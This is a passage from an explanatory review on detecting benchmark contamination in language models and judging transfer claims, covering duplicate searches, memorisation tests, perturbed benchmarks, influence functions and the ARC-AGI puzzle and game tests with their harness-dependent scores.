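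Which view is right depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model can calculate speeds, it doesn't matter that the model practiced the method in training. If the claim is that learning mathematics improved the model's reasoning in general, the shared method could explain any gain, so the researcher has to show that the gain extends to problems that use other methods. Overlap at the fifth level is not a flaw for either claim, as long as the shared habit is part of reasoning. Some habits are not, such as putting answers in a box, which Lyu's models had learned to do.

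Spiesberger and colleagues propose a criterion that does not require defining a method. They train a model on copies of some of a benchmark's questions, then test it on its remaining questions and on a related benchmark. If scores rise only on the first benchmark, they call the generalisation shallow.

### Matching word sequences

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for runs of text that also occur in test questions. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such searches take little enough compute to run on enormous collections, and they are good at finding identical questions.

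Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much these searches miss, using the open training data of Olmo 3. They converted 260 gigabytes of text, including all the fine-tuning data and 1 percent of the pretraining data, into vectors that lie close together when texts have similar content. For each test question, they took up to 100 of the closest texts from each of five datasets. A language model judged whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the question, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged.

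Every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. For example, one task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did this with a different algorithm. For CodeForces, a set of harder programming contest problems, 76 percent of the questions had a duplicate. The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on these duplicates. For CodeForces, the best single method removed 6.5 percent of them, and all methods together removed 10.9 percent. For MBPP, all methods together removed only 0.6 percent.

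Matching word sequences therefore misses most overlap above the first level. It can also flag overlap where there is none, because two unrelated exam questions may share a long instruction about how to write the answer.

The search by meaning also makes errors. When the researchers compared the judge with their own labels, it missed 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It also labeled up to 5.5 percent of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. Even a false alarm rate of 1 percent would give 63 percent of questions at least one false duplicate among 100 candidates (1 − 0.99^100). The second check reduces this risk. False duplicates hardly matter for MBPP, because about 40 percent of the closest matches were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less certain, since only 28 percent of the problems had a duplicate as their single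 closest match.

Spiesberger and colleagues also found a clear case of contamination. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5 percent of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of house puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported a score. The score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage of training, and Spiesberger's group attributes the rise to direct training on the test. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

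### What duplicates do to a score

To test how much duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark's questions. Some copies kept the logic but changed the surface. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program generates from a tree of clues, they kept the tree and generated a new story. For MBPP, they had a model reword the tasks and write different solutions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

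| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Questions with copies in training | Other questions | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing further | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same clues, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| MuSR | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP | Nothing further | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
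| MBPP | Reworded tasks, new solutions | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Similar texts, no duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR the model gained about as much on questions it had never seen as on the copied ones, so it cannot simply have memorised answers. It had learned something about the template that all the mysteries share. Some of the gain may also come from the example solutions, which Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote.

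The researchers describe the MuSR result as shallow generalisation because the score on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, hardly moved. But Olmo 3 already scored near chance on TrueDetective, and they acknowledge that a test that is far too hard cannot show a modest improvement. Reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on HumanEval, a related benchmark, by 11.7 points, which would ordinarily count as transfer. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered the score by almost nine points.

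They also tried what they regard as a natural dose, with four duplicates of each copied question among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three different models scored 10 to 11 points higher on uncopied MuSR questions than versions trained without duplicates. The dose may be too high for MuSR, because they estimated it from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common on the web, and they had found no natural duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the version trained without duplicates got worse.

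### Completing a truncated question

Outsiders can test what a model remembers even when its training data are secret. Wu and colleagues, who had argued that Qwen2.5 memorised test questions, gave models only the first part of each question and let them continue. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and goes on to ask about 2^24 being a perfect nth power. Given only the quoted words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question and then the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

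The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC (a school contest) | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen also answered 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.0 percent of the truncated LiveMathBench questions. The drop on newer tests is the strongest evidence, because if Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it should have guessed some of the new ones too.

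Testing whether a model can complete a truncated question is likely to give false signs of overlap when the model sees too much of the question. Given 80 percent of the text, Qwen completed 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions, and Llama completed 17.8 percent of MATH-500, because the last few words of a question are often predictable. A model may also reach the right answer by luck, as Llama did on one truncated AIME 2025 question despite faulty reasoning.

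The method misses contamination that taught the model the answer but not the wording, such as a translated question. A model that can recite a question may also still work out the answer when it sees the whole text, so 54.6 percent is not an estimate of how many of its correct answers came from memory. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3, a later family. The Qwen3 models did well on truncated questions from MATH-500 and a 2023 contest but very poorly on those from AIME 2025, while a small Llama model scored near zero on all three.

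### Questions written after the training ended

A question written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. This is why researchers like annual contests such as AIME, and why some benchmarks, including LiveMathBench, add questions regularly.

A model may score lower on new questions because it had memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. The model that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics gained less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, and either cause could explain the difference. Comparing it with an older model whose training ended before both exams would help. If the older model also does worse on the 2025 exam, difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

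The approach misses more overlap at the third and fourth levels. The people who write a new contest have read the old ones, so a problem from this year may need the same trick as one from ten years ago. The arithmetic problems that Wu and colleagues generated are an extreme case. Their program joined integers up to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with up to 20 operations. Almost every long expression was new, which rules out contamination, but the method overlapped completely because every model had been trained on addition and multiplication.

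New questions also go out of date once they are online, and developers don't always state exactly when they stopped collecting data.

### Changing the numbers

Another approach is to change a known question in ways that shouldn't matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of its questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers. On the original questions, 21 of 25 models scored above the middle of their range of scores on the variants. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

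Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to math problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One model's score fell by more than 65 percent on problems of this kind. The researchers suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. However, school problems rarely include irrelevant details, so a model may have learned to assume that every number matters, as people used to such exercises might.

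Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison with 20 of the models. A question that is hard with one set of numbers is usually hard with another, so 5,000 variants of 100 questions are not 5,000 independent tests. They allowed for this by giving each question its own baseline. If p is the chance that a model answers correctly, their equation is

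log( p / (1 − p) ) = baseline of the question + c × variant

where "variant" is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original. A negative c means that altering questions lowers the odds of a correct answer. They found a statistically significant effect in only eight of the 20 models.

The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the ranges and found no significant increase. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up their base-10 logarithms, so each extra digit adds about 1. The total is 3.4 for a question with the numbers 44 and 58, and 5.4 for one with 440 and 580. When they added this total to the equation, the effect of altering the question was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

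They then changed how the eight models had to answer. The effect disappeared for Phi-2 when it wrote a program that a computer ran, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. For all but two models, they found a better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

This is good evidence that added difficulty caused part of the fall, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a real fall of a few points can easily miss statistical significance. The agreement among 21 models does not settle the matter either, because they all answered the same questions. If the variants were slightly harder, most models would do worse on them whether or not they had seen the originals. The study covered only open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and far stronger ones have since appeared, so the size of the falls is now mainly of historical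 interest.

### Changing the rules

A researcher can also keep the question and change a rule behind it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks (theirs is a different team from the one that studied Qwen). For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

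The researchers checked that the models had understood the new rule. Before blaming a failure on weak addition, for example, they asked the model for the next whole number after a given one in base 9. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did better than chance under the changed rules but consistently worse than under the usual ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only in the usual case.

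The researchers pointed out that the altered rules may have appeared in the training data. They included base 8 and base 16, which are common in computing, and base 9 and base 11, which are rare, to see whether familiarity mattered. As with changed numbers, a drop in performance may reflect difficulty. Most people would also make more mistakes in base 9, but that would not show that they cannot add.

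*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) continued this approach by having models trained with reinforcement learning reason from rules that contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent for a 3-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes the fall to recitation because the models' written reasoning went back to the real facts. This shows that the models failed to follow the premises, but not that they would reason badly from premises they had no reason to doubt.

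*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that the 2023 tasks only required models to apply a stated rule. A fuller test would also make them infer a fact the problem doesn't state. For example, a problem might say that a customer paid 20 euros for apples at 4 euros a bag, then ask what the same purchase would have cost at 5 euros a bag. The solver has to infer that the customer bought five bags. All eight models in the paper scored lower on school arithmetic problems that needed such an inference, by 6.6 to 24.5 points. GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent without the inference and 68.6 percent with it. Both versions change the original situation, so the drop in scores probably comes from the extra step.

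### Tracing an answer to its sources

Researchers with access to the training data can ask which documents made an answer more likely. The direct way is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes, but nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the result without retraining:

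influence of document x on answer a ≈ g_a · H⁻¹ g_x

Here g_a and g_x are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document, and H is the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the parameters. Without H⁻¹, the formula is the dot product that Yang and colleagues used to predict transfer between domains. A positive result means giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. H is too large to calculate for a language model, so the researchers approximated it.

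The researchers studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical questions, which involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's answer.

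The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. The sample did contain such answers, though. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the researchers found the answer to at least one step in lower-ranked documents.

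Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the numbers differed. Many of these documents gave a formula or computer code for calculating a slope. For the larger model, at least one such document was among the 100 most influential for each of the 20 slope questions. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly did not show this pattern. The models had apparently learned a procedure from many examples and applied it to new numbers, which is overlap at the fourth level.

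This is direct evidence that a model can answer mathematical questions without looking up the answers. It is much weaker evidence of general ability, because the training data demonstrated the procedures needed to answer the questions.

Ruis and colleagues may have missed relevant documents mainly because they examined only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. If the models' pretraining data were as large as Olmo 3's, the sample would be about 0.04 percent of the total and would almost certainly leave out a rare document with a full solution. Ruis and colleagues accept that the models might rely on such documents, but think it unlikely for sums this simple. They also ignored fine-tuning and measured influence through only some of the models' parameters.

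The method can also raise false alarms. Some of the similarity between questions came from how the solutions set out their steps, and the most influential document for one question was unrelated to it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that a benchmark score samples only one facet of an ability, and that tracing works poorly when a model scores near chance. Tracing is therefore least useful for tasks a model can hardly do, and researchers often choose such tasks to test far transfer.

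### Overlap in transfer experiments

Many researchers who run transfer experiments remove test questions from the fine-tuning data, but this does nothing about pretraining.

Subtracting the base model's score removes the effect of contamination only if training doesn't change the size of that effect. Suppose 20 of 100 law questions were in the pretraining data. The base model recalls the answers to eight of them and gives no readable answer to the other 12. After training on mathematics, it sets out its answers more clearly and gets 17 of the 20 right. Its law score has risen by nine points, although it has learned nothing about law and reasons no better, because the training elicited answers it had already memorized. Contamination can also hide transfer, because a base model that already recalls most of the answers has little room to improve.

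Using many benchmarks solves only some of these problems. Kearns suggests that many separate measurements of mathematical reasoning should give a better estimate than one, even if each has faults. Averaging reduces the effect of faults that push scores in different directions, such as errors in the answer keys. But contamination nearly always pushes scores up, and it affects the most popular benchmarks at once, so the average stays too high.

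Researchers can control for secret pretraining data by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model differently and comparing them. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with the Qwen models, fine-tuning one copy with duplicates and one without, so that any earlier exposure affected both. A transfer experiment can use the same design to compare mathematics training with equally long training on something else. This removes effects common to both kinds of training, such as learning the answer format, but not the effect of memorized material that only mathematics training makes the model recall.

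### Open data and controlled training

*NanoKnow* (2026) notes that much of the work linking abilities to pretraining data has used models whose data are unknown. When the data are public, a researcher can search for a test question, count its near-duplicates and check whether a domain appears at all. Outsiders found the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data only because the model's developers had published the data.

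Even when the training data are open, a search can miss overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data, so a question with no match in their sample could still have one in the rest. Shared methods are even harder to find, because two problems can use the same method without sharing any vocabulary. Open models are also less capable than the best commercial models, so results for them may not apply to those models.

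Training from scratch gives the most control, as it did with the small networks that learned to copy digits. On a larger scale, researchers could pretrain two models on the same data, but leave every document about law out of one model's set, and then train both on mathematics. If both models' law scores rose, the gain could not depend on legal text in pretraining. This experiment would be expensive, and hard to do cleanly because novels and news reports also contain a lot about law.

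As an easier compromise, researchers can control only the training that follows pretraining and build the test to match it, as Sun and colleagues did in OMEGA, but they still don't control the base model's pretraining.

### A checklist for claims of transfer

1. Which stages of training did the researchers check for overlap? A search of the fine-tuning data alone leaves out almost everything the model has read.
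2. Did they look for rewordings, or only for matching words?
3. Could the test problems share a method with the training problems? If so, the result supports a claim about that method but not yet one about general ability.
4. Does the gain also appear on questions written after the base model's training ended, or generated for the experiment?
5. If scores fell on altered questions, were those questions harder for people, or for models that had not seen the originals?
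6. Does the gain reach a related benchmark on which the base model scores well above chance and well below the maximum?
7. Does it remain when the marking program accepts answers in any format?
8. Does training on an unrelated domain, or with random rewards, produce the same gain?
9. Does the gain recur with other random seeds and in another family of models?

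## Can a test be built that no model has been prepared for?

Overlap between a test and a model's training data is difficult to find after training, so some researchers try to prevent it when they write the test. They invent problems unlike any already published and keep most of them secret. The most sustained attempt is a series of three tests called ARC-AGI. Chollet published the first in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation released the second in March 2025 and the third in March 2026.

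Language models did badly on each version at first and later did well. They may have become better at new problems, or their developers may have found out what kind of problem to expect.

### The coloured puzzles

A task in ARC-AGI-1 is a puzzle made of coloured grids. The solver sees usually about three examples, each with an input grid and an output grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns the inputs into the outputs and apply it to a new input, and is allowed two attempts.

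In an invented task, each example input might show several rectangles, and each output might show only the largest. If the largest rectangle in the first example is red, "keep the red one" also fits that example, but a second example in which the largest rectangle is blue rules it out. The new input has rectangles of different sizes in different places.

Every task has its own rule, so the answer to one doesn't help with another. *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's report on the third test, gives the average time people need as about 30 seconds. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, and that together they solved all of them.

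The puzzles contain no strictly novel features, because the colours and shapes recur from task to task and only the rule is new. The rules draw only on the knowledge that Chollet recommends for such tests, which children typically have before the age of four, and the public training tasks introduce all of it. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Vakde's small network, which had no pretraining, learned enough from the puzzles in an hour and a half to solve 44 percent of a public evaluation set.

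The Foundation keeps some tasks secret to rule out memorised answers. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. The Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which could leak because testing sends the tasks to the developers' servers. It reserves the fully private set for competitions, where entrants' programs run without internet access.

Even in the first competition, success depended much on human preparation. The 2020 winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which a network is trained further during the test on the examples in each new task.

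ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complicated. People need about five minutes per task. ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which runs to November 2026, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8 percent.

### How developers can prepare for secret puzzles

A puzzle can be unique and secret but still of a familiar kind. If the same designers write the public and private puzzles in the same way, the public ones show developers what to expect. The Foundation describes how a developer could exploit this. A language model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles.

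An invented example shows how quickly such puzzles could cover the possibilities. Suppose every rule combines three concepts out of a list of 60. That makes 34,220 possible combinations. A thousand puzzles with randomly chosen combinations would cover about 3 percent of them. With 100,000 puzzles the share is

1 − (1 − 1/34,220)^100,000 ≈ 95 percent

and with a million it is practically 100 percent. A private puzzle could then have an arrangement of shapes that exists nowhere else, and the model would still almost certainly have practised its combination of concepts. Real designers do not choose from a fixed list, so nobody can calculate the coverage of a real test this way.

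Some competitors openly use generated puzzles. The Nvidia team that won the 2025 competition trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many such puzzles and also used test-time training. The model scored 24 percent on the private tasks, so generated puzzles did not make ARC-AGI-2 easy for a model of that size.

The Foundation believes that the developers of leading commercial models have also covered the space of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles densely, on purpose or by accident. If so, those models' high scores are weak evidence of general ability.

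### The colour code in Gemini's reasoning

The Foundation's main published evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google reasoning model. ARC-AGI's puzzle files store each colour as a digit. The Foundation's prompt gave the model grids of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. But in its reasoning the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called the digit 6 magenta, which matches ARC-AGI's colour code.

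Chance is an unlikely explanation. Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. A model that assigned ten colours to the digits at random would get both of these right one time in 90 (1/10 × 1/9), and it would first have needed a reason to think of colours. Gemini must have learned the code in training and recognised the layout of the puzzles.

The model could have learned the code from ordinary web pages, without any deliberate preparation, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019 and people who write about them or draw them use the same colours. The excerpt does not show that private puzzles leaked, that Google generated practice puzzles, or that knowing the code raised the model's score.

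Researchers could test whether a model depends on the familiar format by giving it the same private puzzles with the digits shuffled or replaced by letters. A large drop in its score would suggest that it does. A stable score would not rule out preparation, because a model that had practised the rules on generated puzzles might apply them just as well to letters.

The Foundation drew a lesson for test designers, which is that private problems have to be unlike the public examples, as well as secret.

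### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to reach it.

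Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers left out numbers, letters, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that made random moves, up to a million at a time, to check that luck alone would not get a player past the first level.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. This is what the Foundation means when it says people can solve 100 percent of the games.

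For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation published about ten tasks for every private one. For ARC-AGI-3, it published 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half of them semi-private and half fully private. The hidden games are harder, use a wider range of mechanics and overlap little with the public ones, so even a million variations on the public games would miss much of the hidden set. Developers can still prepare for the grid, the controls and the division into levels, which all the games share.

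Making the private games different also makes poor scores harder to interpret. A low score could come from unfamiliar mechanics or from greater difficulty, and outsiders cannot examine the games to find out which.

### When are two games too alike?

The designers also wanted the games to differ from each other. As a practical test, they compared the lengths of programs that solve them. Let A and B be the lengths of two separate programs, one for each game, and J the length of a single program that solves both. The games are too alike if

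J ≤ 0.5 × (A + B)

The single program is at most half as long as the two separate programs combined. Here are some invented lengths, in lines of code.

| Program for game 1 (A) | Program for game 2 (B) | One program for both (J) | Saving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 450 | 55% | Too alike |
| 500 | 500 | 550 | 45% | Different enough |
| 300 | 700 | 700 | 30% | Different enough |
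| 500 | 500 | 950 | 5% | Different enough |

The top row is possible only if the separate programs are longer than they need to be, because the 450-line program could replace either of them. This might happen if programmers wrote a solution tailored to each game and then found one search method that works on both.

The rule is very lenient if the separate programs are already as short as possible. A program that solves both games must be at least as long as the shortest program for each, so it can never be shorter than half the total. It can equal half only when the same program solves both games without additions. In the second row, a programmer who has solved game 1 needs only about 50 more lines to handle game 2. By Chollet's measure of how hard it is to go from one task to another, the difficulty would be about 50/500, or 0.1, which is very low. In the third row, the program for game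 2 already solves game 1, yet both pairs would pass.

The Foundation reasonably claims only that games that fail this test are probably too similar. Passing it is weak evidence that a game is new. The test compares two games with each other, but transfer depends on how a game compares with everything the model has learned. The designers also tried to avoid resemblances to existing video games, but they could not compare their games with a model's secret training data.

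### Counting moves

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the number of actions the model took, and h is the median number among people who completed the level. An action is a move in the game, so thinking doesn't count. If the median is 10 actions, a model that takes 14 gets 51 percent, and one that took 100 would get 1 percent. The Foundation stops a model after five times the human median, by which point it could score at most 4 percent on the level.

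Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15, so a model that completes only the first three levels gets at most 6/15, or 40 percent. The final score is the average over all games.

Counting actions is a rough way to apply Chollet's idea of efficiency, treating each action as a unit of experience. It leaves out the player's prior knowledge and the computing it used. Running GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, once on the 55 semi-private games cost about $26,000, or $475 per game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

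Models' scores are easy to misread next to the statement that people solve 100 percent of the games, because the human figure means that at least two people finished each game, while the models' scores measure efficiency. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. People who gave up got no credit for the remaining levels, and squaring the ratio further lowers the score of anyone slower than the median.

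### From under 1 percent to 100 percent

At the launch in March 2026, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results in percent for several leading models. The standard setup is the same for every company, and the adapted setup uses the developer's own way of managing the model's memory during a game.

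| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation announced on 4 December. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had given 79 percent in November. By either figure, Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup, although Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on the adapted one. The Foundation's table lists 97.7 percent for Fable without naming the setup, presumably the adapted one.

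The early scores are not strictly comparable with the later ones because the Foundation changed its prompt when it tested Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5 percent. The new prompt invited models to carry notes forward from one move to the next (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*).

Models that did well on the puzzles did not always do well on the games. In the Foundation's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar ARC-AGI-2 score, 83.9 percent, but scored 72.4 percent on the games. Inkling may have had more preparation for the puzzles than for the games, or it may lack an ability that only the games require, such as keeping track of a plan over many moves. The table gives only one figure for each model on each test, so a difference in setup cannot be ruled out either.

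### What the setup contributes

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. Its researchers found that the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes on them, but not the plans behind them. When the record of a game grew beyond 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

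OpenAI changed both settings to match its products, keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its official score, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the comparison used the same model on the same games, so the settings probably caused the rise.

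The Foundation replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In September, the Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with and without such settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks.

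| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

When its reasoning was preserved, the model did almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort. On the standard setup, more effort mostly helped, but the model did twice as well with no effort as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible reply, which the standard setup keeps.

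The adapted setup gave Astra a better memory but no strategy for the games, whereas people had written a strategy into the harness that took Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game. Astra could work out nearly all the games when it kept its earlier thinking, so most of its failures on the standard setup seem to come from losing track of that thinking. People playing the games can remember their earlier thinking, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

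The Foundation defends the standard setup by arguing that a future system with general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down and solve the games that way. That ability is useful, but it differs from working out unfamiliar rules, and a single score mixes the two. ARC Prize now reports results for the two setups separately.

Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scored 62.7 percent with the Foundation's own software. On that standard setup, the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent is still very large.

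Claims for other harnesses need more caution. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands software, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, compared with 30.2 percent officially. This was presumably a result on the public games, since outsiders do not have the hidden ones. To show how little a public score can mean, the Foundation released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying people's moves.

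### Were the models prepared for the games?

The Foundation distinguishes two ways of preparing for ARC-AGI-3. Developers can prepare for the public games themselves, as the replay program does, so the official leaderboard leaves out scores on those games. They can also prepare for games of this type, by training on many imitations or by writing strategies into a harness. The Foundation wants the official leaderboard to show how well models do without either kind of preparation, which Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation. It promises this only "to the extent possible", and it cannot inspect the training data of a commercial model.

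Entrants in the Foundation's competition prepare openly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open-source Chinese language model that had to play without internet access, on one graphics card, within nine hours. The agent tries short series of moves to test its guesses about a game's rules. It keeps files of rules it has confirmed, guesses it has ruled out and scripts it can reuse. The test games do not change the model's parameters, so these files are the only way the agent can keep what it learns beyond its working memory.

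The agent scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. Some of its success came from Frieder's preparation. He designed the agent for these games and tried a version with further reinforcement learning. He attributes the score to a combination of many design and training choices. The result is good evidence that a system prepared for the format can learn the rules of particular new games, but it doesn't show much about how the same model would approach a new kind of test.

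There is no such account of GPT-6 Astra's preparation, only of how it played. On the adapted setup at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The Foundation found that once a model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

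Astra also wrote notes in a shorthand it had made up, recording the positions of objects and the planned order of moves. In a separate run, where it could execute code, it wrote a program to find its way through the maze game, added others for the guards and the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen. A model replaying stored solutions would not need these steps, so they show that Astra was working out the rules as it played. However, the games in these examples are presumably public ones that OpenAI could have seen.

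Astra could still have learned to play like this by practicing on thousands of similar games. Its training and the test would then overlap in a useful habit of reasoning: exploring, testing a guess and recording the result. If Astra did learn this habit from imitations of ARC-AGI-3, its score shows that it can apply the habit to new games in that format. It would take a separate test to show whether it can also apply the habit to other kinds of problem.

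The Foundation regards Astra's result as "meaningful progress towards generalization", but not as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

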